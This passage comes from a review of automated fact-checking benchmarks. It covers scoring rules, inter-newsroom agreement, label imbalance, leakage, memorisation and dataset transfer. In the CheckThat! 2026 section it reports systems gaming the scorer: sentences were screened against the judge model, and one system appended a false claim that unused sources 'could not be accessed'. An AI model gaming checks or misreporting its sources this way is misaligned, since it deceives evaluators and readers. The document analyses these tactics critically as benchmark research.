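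- **Citation recall** is the share of cited sentences that their sources support, according to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model.
- **Citation precision** also requires every source attached to a sentence to be needed. If each sentence cites one source, precision and recall are the same.
- **Evidence coverage** measures completeness as the share of the supplied documents that the article cites.

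Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, give the results for all 11 teams on 1,158 claims. These are some of them:

| Team | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1st) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| UTS (2nd) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| DS@GT ARC (3rd) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
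| UCPH RMT (5th) | 0.364 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.993 | 0.419 |
| Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

Outsider won because its citations were much better than anyone else's. But its citation precision and recall are identical, so the same measurement makes up half of its average. If the organisers had combined the two citation scores into one before averaging, UTS would have won with 0.545 and Outsider would have scored 0.504.

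UTS came second without using a language model to write anything. For each document, its program copies a sentence, usually from near the beginning, into a template consisting of "According to", the website's name, the sentence and the link. The program first checks each sentence with Llama 3.2 1B, the same model the scorer uses as judge, so that it can replace any sentence the judge would reject. Scores fell when Galat and Rizoiu had two versions of Qwen3 write the articles instead, although they tried this on at most 50 claims. They say their templates do not produce the kind of prose that fact-checking journalism needs.

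Coverage was even easier to raise. The rules describe it as the share of evidence that an article cites correctly, but the scorer only checks for the link. Truong and Tian's system, which used Llama 3.1 8B, set aside documents that were nearly empty or seemed unrelated to the claim, then added a sentence at the end of the article listing them as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". That statement is false for documents that were accessed but set aside as irrelevant, and a fact-checker who published it would have to correct it. Truong and Tian acknowledge that the sentence is there for the scorer and does not reflect use of the sources. Almost all of their system's lead over the baseline, which used GPT-5 mini, came from coverage.

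A stronger judge than Llama 3.2 1B would make fewer mistakes about whether a source supports a sentence. But a system could still list documents it had not used, and the citation scores would still miss invented facts in sentences without citations, because they ignore those sentences. None of the four measures directly checks that the article explains the verdict it was given.

The entailment score comes closest to measuring the argument, since the journalist's article contains one. Only four of the 11 teams beat the baseline on it, and the winner was not among them. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, think their own low score reflects the weakness that fact-checkers had noticed in Sahnan and colleagues' study, where sentences had good sources but did not form an argument. Length may also have lowered the score, because their system was told to write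 250 to 450 words while the journalists' articles averaged about 2,100, so much of the original had no counterpart in the generated version. A short, clear explanation could therefore lose points even if it suited many readers. Struß and colleagues also planned to have a language model compare pairs of articles for writing quality, as a secondary measure outside the main score.

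## What does a verdict mean, and do fact-checkers agree on it?

Verdict scores measure how well a system's verdicts match the gold verdicts, which are assumed to be correct. In most datasets of real claims, each gold verdict started as one organisation's rating on its own scale, and researchers then converted that rating to a label from a shorter list. A system can therefore lose points because it misjudged a claim, because of how the researchers converted the rating, or because of whose rating they used.

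### Six ratings, four labels or two

Organisations divide up the ground between true and false in different ways. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, and Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, describe several of the scales:

| Organisation | Ratings |
|---|---|
| PolitiFact | True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire |
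| Snopes | Five steps from True to False, plus others such as Unproven, Miscaptioned and Satire |
| The Washington Post | One Pinocchio (shading the facts) to four (a "whopper") |
| Australian Associated Press | True, Mostly True, Mixture, Mostly False, False, Misleading, Unproven |
| Logically | True, Partly True, Misleading, False |

FactCheck.org has no rating scale and states its conclusions in words. Research datasets usually have fewer labels than PolitiFact has ratings. Of the 65 new datasets that Zerong and colleagues reviewed, 17 have two labels and most of the others have three.

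Fact-checkers can give the same claim different verdicts. On 24 February 2026, US president Donald Trump told Congress that more Americans were working "than at any time in the history of our country". FactCheck.org's *FactChecking Trump's State of the Union Address* called this accurate but noted that it ignores population growth. ABC News's *Trump touts 'roaring' economy in State of the Union* (Zahn, Murray and Chang, 2026) labelled it "True, but missing relevant context". Trump repeated the sentence on 27 March, and *Trump says more Americans are working today than ever* (Jacobson, 2026) rated it Half True.

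Employment had reached a record 158.6 million in January and slipped to 158.5 million in February. The sentence was literally correct on the figures available for the first speech and slightly wrong on those available for the second. The Journal's *Trump boasts about the economy but there's more to the story* reported that the number of jobs was setting records again later in the year. The larger problem throughout was that employment usually grows with the population, so almost any president can claim a record. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job was 80.7%, below its peak of 81.9% in 2000, and the economy had added fewer than 11,000 jobs a month in Trump's second term.

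The table shows where Jacobson's Half True would probably end up under different sets of labels:

| Labels | Probable label | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact's six ratings | Half True | Judge how much the missing context matters |
| True, partially true, false, other | Partially true | Notice that something is missing or wrong |
| AVeriTeC's four verdicts | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | Look for context that the speaker left out |
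| Supported, refuted, not enough evidence | Supported on January's figure, refuted on February's | Compare one number with the record |
| True, false | Wherever the developer puts Half True | Learn the developer's convention |

The last row can change whether most claims in a dataset are labelled true or false. PolitiFact's *Economy* page lists 1,986 ratings of economic claims, and Half True is the most common with 470. If a developer counts Half True as true, 61% of the claims are labelled true, but if the developer counts it as false, 63% are labelled false.

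Scales also change over time. In 2011 PolitiFact renamed its Barely True rating Mostly False. W. Gardner Selby of PolitiFact Texas quoted a reader who had complained that "barely true" still means true. PolitiFact also used to define Half True as "accurate" but missing important details. It now uses "partially accurate" instead. Trump's February claim fits the older wording better. A dataset that covers many years can mix the two definitions under one label.

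### What a rating takes into account

Most of Jacobson's article is about what Trump left out. Weak job growth doesn't contradict his statement, so annotators who only had to decide whether a table of employment totals supports it would have no reason to mention job growth. They would be answering a narrower question than PolitiFact's editors, who consider what impression the statement gives.

Fact-checkers also have to decide what a speaker meant, which can affect the rating, but they mostly avoid judging whether the speaker was lying. The National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality* reports that Jacobson and Glenn Kessler, who wrote The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, avoid the word "lie" because it implies that the speaker knew the statement was false.

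Snopes states in *Fact Check Ratings* that each rating applies to the specific wording of the claim printed on the fact-check. Snopes writes that wording itself, often to summarise a rumour that circulates in many versions. If a dataset's annotators rewrite the claim but keep the rating, the rating may no longer fit.

### How often organisations agree

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Chloe Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both had checked only about one in 10 statements. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range. A 2017 working paper put the kappa for agreement at 0.52 and called this much too low for social science coding (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, 2017).

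Lee and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a larger sample. They collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022, and matched claims automatically by the words they shared. They found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims. After they merged Pants on Fire with False, the ratings were identical for 521 of these, or 70%. They then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed:

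| Reason | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes had a more specific rating | 98 | Ratings such as Miscaptioned or Satire, which PolitiFact lacks |
| Different focus | 59 | Congress had not voted itself a 21% pay rise. Snopes chose False, PolitiFact Mostly False because office budgets had risen |
| Different claims | 57 | "Five people died" in the Capitol riot (True) matched with "only one person died" (False) |
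| Different dates | 13 | Snopes rated a rumour about the rapper DMX's vaccination Unproven. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False |
| Contradiction | 1 | See below |

The single contradiction concerned a claim that the politician Ben Carson had said illegal immigrants caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Carson had written "anyone". Snopes thought he meant illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

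Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree closely. That is reasonable if agreement means not contradicting each other on the facts. But the 59 differences in focus are also differences of judgement, and a system trained on Snopes and tested on PolitiFact would lose a point for each one. Excluding the 57 mismatched pairs raises the agreement to 75%. That figure is uncertain because the researchers read only the pairs with different ratings, and some pairs with matching ratings may also be about different claims. Some of the agreement is also due to chance, since both organisations rate most claims false.

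Individual writers may also differ in how they rate claims. In the appendix *Rating preference across authors*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) show that some Snopes writers gave more extreme ratings and others more middle ones, though this may be because they covered different subjects.

Markowitz and colleagues treated the scales as matters of degree. They took 513 statements from Trump's first presidency that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and found 77% of them in The Washington Post's database of Trump's false and misleading claims. This overlap is much larger than the one Lim found because the Post had tried to cover everything Trump said. For the 109 statements rated on both scales, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.45, and most differences were of one step. The Post consistently gave severe ratings to statements that PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire, but the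 number of Pinocchios it gave to Half True statements looked almost random.

The researchers also report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. This is hard to test with their data because the Post's database has no true statements. A better test was to search the database for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, which turned up only one.

*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger collection for studying agreement, with 118,112 fact-checked claims in English from 39 organisations. Only 2,977 distinct claims, under 3%, were checked by more than one organisation, and these account for 7,327 of the fact-checks. The claims were matched automatically, using a threshold that gave 95% correct matches in a sample, and nobody checked the final matches by hand.

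Measuring agreement in FACTors also requires a common scale. Altuncu and colleagues converted 68 common short ratings by hand and trained a RoBERTa model to assign one of six labels to the remaining fact-checks, about 46,000 of them. The model was right 85% of the time in testing. The researchers corrected low-confidence labels, but the model's remaining mistakes could look like disagreements between newsrooms.

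Altuncu and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, including one by Lelo on Brazil's 2022 election. The rates of identical verdicts are surprisingly close:

| Study | Fact-checks | Overlapping | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | 1,503 from two US organisations | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 22,349 from two US organisations | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Lelo | 600 from five Brazilian organisations | 142 | 97 (68%) |

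The studies therefore differ more in what they count as disagreement than in their numbers. Lim counts it as a disagreement when one fact-checker rates a claim False and another rates it Mostly False, as would a program that calculates accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute many such cases to differences in rating scale or focus. The overlapping claims are also few and unusual in being popular enough for two newsrooms to cover, so the agreement rates may not hold for other claims.

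These results don't set a strict upper limit on a system's score. A system that learned PolitiFact's habits could match PolitiFact's ratings more often than Snopes does. But some of that extra accuracy would come from imitating one newsroom, and Poynter (2017) describes choosing a rating as an editorial method rather than a scientific one.

### The two hardest verdicts

In the 2024 AVeriTeC campaign, most systems were poor at recognising claims that were neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted. Schlichtkrull and colleagues calculated the AVeriTeC score separately for each gold verdict:

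| Gold verdict | Average of all systems | TUDA_MAI (1st) | HUMANE (2nd) | Papelo (5th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Refuted | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Not enough evidence | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Papelo scored zero on the two rare verdicts because its team deliberately prevented the system from using them, after finding that its language model, GPT-4o, chose them too often. The system could therefore score nothing on about 15% of the test claims, but it made fewer mistakes on the other 85%. This made sense for the competition, but a fact-checker would not want a tool that can never report that the evidence is insufficient.

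Other systems had the option but still tended to answer "refuted" when the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. The teams rated one another's evidence and chose a verdict based on it. When a rater found the evidence insufficient, the system had answered "refuted" 60% of the time and "not enough evidence" 22% of the time. When a rater found it conflicting, the system had answered "refuted" 54% of the time. A mismatch with the gold evidence can't explain these cases, because the raters were judging the evidence the systems had found. Newer models may be more cautious, but developers had little reason to make them so under the 2024 scoring.

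Labels are also less reliable when the verdict is "not enough evidence". Zerong and colleagues had two annotators relabel 50 claims from HealthFC, a dataset of health claims, using the evidence sentences supplied with it. Each annotator matched the gold verdict for 38 claims, or 76%. Of the 25 claims with the gold verdict "not enough evidence", one annotator matched 15 and the other 17. One annotator counted the finding that antibiotics shortened an illness for only five people in 100 as partial support for the claim that they speed up healing. Even after long discussions, the two could not settle all their disagreements. Better models would not remove this difficulty, because people reading the same sentences can reasonably disagree about how much evidence is enough.

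A verdict of "not enough evidence" can also be temporary. With the rumour about DMX, Snopes and PolitiFact could each have been right on the day they published.

### What lopsided verdicts do to scores

The rare verdicts have little effect on overall accuracy because there are so few of them. These are the shares in AVeriTeC and AVerImaTeC, its counterpart with images, which Cao and colleagues describe. The last column is the macro-F1 of a system that always answers "refuted":

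| Data | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | Not enough evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, training | 27.6% | 56.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC, newest 2024 test claims | 17.3% | 66.5% | 4.1% | 12.1% | 0.20 |
| AVerImaTeC, training | 1.6% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.24 |
| AVerImaTeC, test | 13.9% | 78.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 0.22 |

A system that always answered "refuted" would have an accuracy of 95.3% on AVerImaTeC's training data but a macro-F1 of only 0.24. The campaigns don't rank systems by macro-F1, though, and requiring evidence only partly prevents such a system from scoring well. If it found adequate evidence for every AVerImaTeC test claim, it would score 0.78, well above the winner's 0.55.

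The training data also has only about six claims with conflicting evidence, far too few to learn from. The test set has about seven, so one more correct answer would raise a system's result on that verdict by about 14 percentage points.

Conflicting evidence is rare in AVeriTeC partly because of how the dataset's developers define it. More than 60% of PolitiFact's economic ratings are Mostly True, Half True or Mostly False, whereas AVeriTeC's annotators put about 4% of the newest claims under conflicting evidence, their only middle category. The two collections cover different subjects, but some claims that PolitiFact would place in the middle are probably labelled "supported" or "refuted" in AVeriTeC.

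### One gold verdict or several

AVeriTeC's organisers discard claims on which two pairs of annotators disagree. AmbiFC, a dataset that Max Glockner and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the separate judgements of several annotators, including where they disagree. It has about 10,000 claims derived from real questions, with Wikipedia passages as evidence. Annotators disagreed more often when a claim was underspecified or the evidence only made it probable. The researchers also trained models to predict the distribution of the annotators' answers.

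Suppose three of five annotators choose "supported" and two choose "not enough evidence". A dataset with one gold verdict records "supported". A dataset like AmbiFC can record the shares 0.6 and 0.4. One simple way to score a system's predicted shares q against the annotators' shares p is:

distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

A system that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 has a distance of 0. A system that assigns a probability of 1 to "supported" has a distance of 0.4, although both would be scored as correct against the single verdict. The extra information could help a fact-checker decide which claims need a second opinion.

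There are good reasons to keep a single verdict as well. PolitiFact's editors discuss a claim until they can publish one rating, and if a tool reports a 60/40 split, they still have to decide on that rating. Collecting several judgements per claim also costs more. Some disagreement is error, and recording it as ambiguity would reward systems for predicting mistakes. Zerong and colleagues describe a claim about colorectal cancer paired with evidence about colon cancer, where annotators without medical knowledge had to look up how the terms were related.

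Disagreement between newsrooms is more informative because each verdict comes with a published argument. Altuncu and colleagues keep these verdicts separate in FACTors and object to settling disagreements by majority vote, which treats every organisation as equally reliable. They propose weighting organisations by credibility instead, but in their demonstration credibility rises with factors such as the number of fact-checks and the length of the articles, neither of which shows that a verdict is right.

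For ambiguous claims like Trump's, reporting each verdict with its date and reasons would be more useful than taking a vote. AVeriTeC's organisers already collect four verdicts on each claim they discard for disagreement, so they could release those claims as a separate test with little extra work.

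## Can a system score well without verifying the claim?

A system gets credit for matching the gold verdict, even if it didn't weigh the evidence. It may have relied on wording that is common in false claims, found the published fact-check among its documents, or memorised the answer during training.

### Guessing from the wording

FEVER's annotators often made a claim false by adding "not", so a model can learn to associate the word with false claims. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT on FEVER's claims without any evidence. It gave the right verdict for 61.7% of the validation claims, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same verdict. The network that won the 2018 shared task, which also read the evidence, scored only about eight points higher.

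Some phrases nearly settle the verdict by themselves:

| Phrase in the claim | Refuted, training claims | Refuted, validation claims |
|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 83% | 90% |
| "yet to" | 90% | 96% |
| "refused to" | 87% | 97% |
| "only ever" | 86% | 82% |

BERT might also have classified some claims correctly using facts it learned from Wikipedia during training. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only model twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, so most of its accuracy came from patterns in FEVER itself.

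They then built a test in which the wording is useless. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same verdict but opposite facts, then swapped the evidence between the two. One set concerns a man named Stanley Williams:

| | Evidence: he belonged to a gang with roots in Los Angeles | Evidence: he was born in Havana and never left Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: he stayed in Cuba his whole life | Refuted | Supported |
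| Claim: he moved from Cuba to California at 15 | Supported | Refuted |

In the new pairs, each claim appears once with each verdict, so a model that uses only the claim gets exactly half right. The accuracy of BERT with evidence fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new pairs, and that of the 2018 winners' network fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

Some of that drop may have other causes. Evidence about a gang doesn't show that Williams moved at 15, so "not enough evidence" would be a fair answer to that pair. However, two people who relabelled a sample agreed with 94% of the verdicts. Some of the invented evidence contradicts well-known facts, such as a passage in which the basketball player Magic Johnson never played for the Lakers. But scores this close to 50% are hard to explain if the models were mainly comparing claims with evidence. Schuster and colleagues also retrained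 BERT with extra weight on claims in which a give-away phrase appears with an unusual verdict, such as supported claims containing "did not". This raised its score by only 3.3 points. The best result listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (late 2020) was 66%.

Tests for such cues can miss some of them. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets*, Thibault, Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues (2024) tried to predict verdicts from the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. FEVER passed, with a macro-F1 of 41% against 50% for random guessing, but they had first removed very common words, which normally include "did" and "not". They did find cues in other datasets. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, nearly all the tweets that mention politicians are labelled false. In Twitter16, another collection of tweets, the first three digits of a tweet's ID, which reflect when it was posted,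 predicted the verdict with an F1 of 96.5%.

Claim-only models also do fairly well on claims from published fact-checks, where no annotator invented the falsehoods. V and colleagues report that a RoBERTa model given only the claim had a macro-F1 of 0.51 on QuanTemp++, a dataset of numerical claims. It scored 0.59 with evidence and 0.63 with the published fact-check. FactCheck.org's staff also start with statements that look wrong to them, so a claim-only model might help them decide what to investigate, but its verdict is not evidence of what they would find.

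According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), adding evidence raised a RoBERTa model's accuracy on FEVER from 61.5% to 88.9%. On MultiFC and LIAR-Plus, the same kind of model did better without the evidence.

Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tried the reverse and hid the claim. They used 13,581 PolitiFact claims and 5,069 Snopes claims from MultiFC. The evidence was the short extracts that Google had shown for the top ten results. These are the macro-F1 scores for BERT:

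| What the model saw | PolitiFact | Snopes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Evidence only | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The model performed best when it was not given the claim. Hansen and colleagues point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same search results, in which case a model that ignores the claim would have to give both the same verdict.

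### Finding the answer in the evidence

The search results that MultiFC supplies as evidence often reveal the verdict. MultiFC's developers removed pages from the organisation that published each fact-check, but not other organisations' checks of the same claim or posts that repeated the verdict. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) looked for fact-checkers' web addresses and tell-tale phrases in the evidence attached to 16,244 false MultiFC claims, and found leakage for 69.7% of them. For a rumour that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his entire estate to an LGBT group, the evidence included a Pinterest page with the words "Fake news reports that".

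Glockner and colleagues then trained BERT on claims and evidence together. Its macro-F1 was 0.60 on PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence and 0.26 on those without. The two groups contain different claims, but a further test on the same claims, with and without the leaks, confirmed that the leaks mattered.

Removing the leaks leaves little evidence against the false claims. The researchers read the evidence paired with 100 false claims for which their search had found no leak. They found leaks for 32 of the claims and other evidence against only 15.

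Better searching would not completely solve this, because often nothing contradicts a false claim when it first spreads. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was really about gas extraction. A news report about the gas protest doesn't contradict the claim, since there could have been two protests. It becomes counter-evidence only when someone establishes that the claim is about the same protest, for instance by tracing it back to its source. Once a fact-checker has published this connection, a system can find it by searching for the claim and skip the hardest part of the work.

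To see how common this is, the researchers studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims, leaving out those that depended on analysing images:

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Traced what it was based on and showed that this did not support it | 35 |
| Traced it to a source that is not credible, such as a satirical article | 14 |
| Found evidence that contradicts it directly | 20 |
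| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on experts' statements | 1 |

Only the 20 claims in the third row suit a system that searches for contradicting documents. The sample is small and comes from two American organisations, and some claims fit more than one row. A reader can't tell from a claim's wording which row it belongs in. For example, the fact-checkers refuted the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate by tracing the number to a ten-year-old American aid document. From its wording, it looks like a claim to check against official statistics, but no comparable statistics existed.

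Glockner and colleagues reviewed 16 datasets. Ten contained real-world false claims, but none of those ten had evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks. AVeriTeC, which appeared the following year, was designed to meet both conditions.

### The 2024 knowledge store

AVeriTeC's 2024 campaign had a leak anyway. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discovered during the competition that an error with date formats had let pages published after the claim into the knowledge store. Some of these pages were fact-checks of the test claims. The error affected only the 1,215 new test claims, so the organisers calculated separate scores for the original 1,000:

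| Team | Evidence source | Original 1,000 claims | New 1,215 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI | Store | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| HUMANE | Store | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| AIC CTU | Store | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Dunamu-ml | Store | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Papelo | Google | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| SynApSe | Google | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The organisers concluded that the leak had not given any group of teams a major advantage. The ranking was roughly the same on both parts, and SynApSe scored higher on the new claims without using the store, which suggests that those claims were somewhat easier.

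Their own figures leave more room for doubt. Of the teams that described their systems, the 12 that used the store scored on average about five points higher on the new claims than on the original ones, while the three that used Google scored slightly lower. Three teams are too few to prove that the leak caused this difference, but a leak would produce the same pattern. The leak may also have affected the order near the top, since AIC CTU came third overall but would have been fifth on the original claims alone.

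After the competition, the organisers rebuilt the store with the correct date limit, removed the fact-checks, and opened a new evaluation page for the new store. Results from the two stores are not strictly comparable, so anyone quoting a score on the 2024 test should say which store the system used.

### Why date limits fail

Even a correctly set date limit lets later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's "before:" filter, which is supposed to return only pages older than a given date. The audit used 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the date, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's date filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

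Some pages had an old publication date but had been updated since. Others showed links to newer articles beside the old text, or had unreliable dates in their metadata. Sometimes the absence of an event from a page was also a clue.

The leaks also made forecasts look much better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. A language model scored 0.24 with leak-free documents and 0.10 with documents that strongly or directly revealed the answer.

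These were forecasting questions, so the percentages don't carry over to fact-checks. But V and colleagues used the same "before:" filter to keep later pages out of QuanTemp++, so its evidence may still include some.

AVeriTeC has a similar problem, because some of its evidence comes from web pages dated after the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their annotation process avoided such evidence. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) checked the page dates and found that, of 2,232 answers whose pages had a trustworthy date, 419 (18.8%) came from these later pages. More than half of the answers examined had no trustworthy date, so the overall share is unknown. A later page also may not reveal the verdict. Still, 18.8% is too high to treat AVeriTeC as a record of what a fact-checker could have known when the claim was made.

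Saving copies of web pages on the day a claim appears would avoid most of these problems, but for old claims such copies exist only if an archive happened to save the right pages.

### Remembering the answer

Even with clean evidence, a language model can label a test claim correctly without checking it if its training text included the fact-check. This can happen when the fact-check was published before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Thibault and colleagues tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 24 datasets, with and without web search. On FEVER it scored 89.2% without search and 88.6% with it. It did better without search on 10 of the 24 datasets, so a high score on those 10 is poor evidence that a system can find and use sources.

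One way to detect memorisation is to compare a model's results on claims from before and after its training cutoff. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) built the *VeriTaS* dataset for this and have committed to adding claims every quarter until at least the end of 2028. It has 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages, with 1,000 for each quarter since the start of 2020. Many include images or videos.

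Language models carry out most of the steps in building VeriTaS. They rewrite each published claim to make sense on its own, then read the fact-check and score the claim from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (acceptable), with 0 for complete uncertainty. In a check of 204 claims, these scores led to the same broad verdict as human annotators' scores 97.5% of the time. The main measure for systems is mean squared error. If the gold score is 1, an answer of 0 has a squared error of 1 and an answer of −1 has a squared error of 4, so a reversed verdict is penalized four times as much as an undecided one.

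Without web search, all the models did worse on claims from after their cutoff. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, and the error for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. The models also did worse on later text-only claims, so the growing share of videos does not explain the increase.

Search made up for much of this. On claims from the first quarter of 2026, it reduced the error of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.45 to 0.18 and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 0.63 to 0.28. It didn't help GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Some of the improvement from search could be leakage, if pages published after the claim got through despite the rule against using them.

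VeriTaS reintroduces the problem of written claims. Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks produced an acceptable claim, so Rothermel and colleagues had language models write corrected versions of false ones until half the claims in each quarter were acceptable. They found that systems did not do noticeably better on the corrected claims, but concede that a system trained to exploit their style might.

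### What a drop after the cutoff shows

*Matter-of-Fact* (2025) reports nearly identical scores before and after the cutoff for claims from materials science papers, and attributes the models' success to reasoning rather than memory. But *Test of Time* (2025) found that a drop could disappear when a language model rephrased the test questions without changing the answers, so a model may have memorised the material even if its scores don't drop.

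A new claim may also concern something old, as *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) notes. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), He, Cheng and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 901 English claims from the last three months of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-check of each from memory. A program then compared the evidence in each model's article with the evidence in the published fact-check. The evidence matched closely on all three of their measures for between 17% and 29% of the claims, depending on the model.

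One such claim, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so a walrus could sleep. This had happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump, the US president's son, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model could reject it using his birth year, 2006, and the constitutional minimum age for senators, 30.

He and colleagues then let the models search the web and compared their scores on the two groups of claims. All six did better on the claims they could already fact-check from memory. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap, with a macro-F1 of 61.2% on those claims and 49.9% on the rest. It scored highest on the first group, but GPT-5.2 scored highest on the second, so the choice of claims can change which model ranks first.

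He and colleagues call the matching claims "potentially contaminated", but the label covers both a model repeating the verdict of a fact-check it was trained on and a model using background knowledge, such as how old a senator must be, as a journalist would. Well-documented subjects are also easier to search for, which could explain part of the gap even if memory played no role.

### When using an earlier fact-check is fair

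Fact-checkers use earlier fact-checks too, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. Looking for them is the second item on PolitiFact's checklist, and for 10% of AVeriTeC's newest test claims, the annotators recorded that the fact-checkers had referred to another fact-check. A tool that didn't use them would be worse at the job. Glockner and colleagues agree that existing fact-checks are highly valuable for catching repeated claims. Their objection concerns tests of whether a system can refute new claims.

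Whether a system can fairly use an existing fact-check depends on when the fact-check was published and what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a test includes Mitch Daniels's claim of 11 February 2011 about interest on the debt. PolitiFact had checked a similar claim by Rand Paul three months earlier, so a system should be free to use that check. But Graves's article about Daniels did not appear until 17 February. If the system finds that article in its evidence or remembers it from training, the test no longer measures whether the system could have checked the claim on the day of the speech.

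The same article would be fair evidence for checking Mike Pence's version in 2023, although its budget figures were out of date by then. It would also be the right answer in a claim-matching test where someone repeats Daniels's words a month later. Organisers could show this difference by reporting separate scores for claims that had already been fact-checked when they were made and claims that had not. A newsroom that mostly deals with recurring rumours would look at the first score, and one that covers live speeches would need the second as well.

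## Does a system that wins on one dataset do well on another?

Developers usually train and test a system on a single dataset, so its score partly reflects how well it suits that dataset's wording, topics and labelling rules. Fact-checkers don't know in advance what the next claim will be about, so a test on unfamiliar claims better matches their work. Scores have often dropped sharply in such tests, though the datasets themselves cause some of the drop.

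### Two climate datasets

*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) applied FEVER's method to real claims about climate change. The researchers collected statements from the internet, drawing equally on scientifically informed and sceptical sources, and climate scientists picked out 1,535 that could be checked. A program found five relevant Wikipedia sentences for each claim. At least two people then labelled each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither. A claim with both supporting and refuting sentences counted as "disputed".

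A system trained on FEVER using the language model ALBERT got 77.7% of verdicts right on FEVER but 38.8% on Climate-FEVER, excluding the latter's disputed claims. Always answering "supported" would have scored 47% on the same Climate-FEVER claims. FEVER's few climate claims are short and simple, while real ones often combine several assertions. Climate-FEVER's labelling was also looser. For a claim that losing Greenland's ice sheet would raise the oceans by six metres, scientists accepted a sentence with a slightly different figure as support. Annotators often disagreed, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.33.

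ClimateCheck uses research papers as evidence instead of Wikipedia. Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm (2025), in *The ClimateCheck Dataset*, linked 435 claims in the style of social media posts to abstracts from a collection of 394,269. Five graduate students in climate science labelled 3,048 claim-abstract pairs. Each verdict applies to one pair, so one abstract can support a claim while another doesn't settle it.

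The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote 887 of the 1,325 claims gathered for the dataset as tweets. These 887 came from formal sources, including 741 from Climate-FEVER. A sentence about the decline of Arctic sea ice became "The Arctic sea ice is in trouble!", followed by a call to action and two hashtags. The two climate datasets therefore share many claims but differ in wording and evidence.

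### Nine models on four datasets

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) report the broadest transfer test so far in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* They ran nine models on AVeriTeC, SciFact and the two climate datasets, and scored the search for evidence separately from the verdicts. Usmanova also helped create ClimateCheck.

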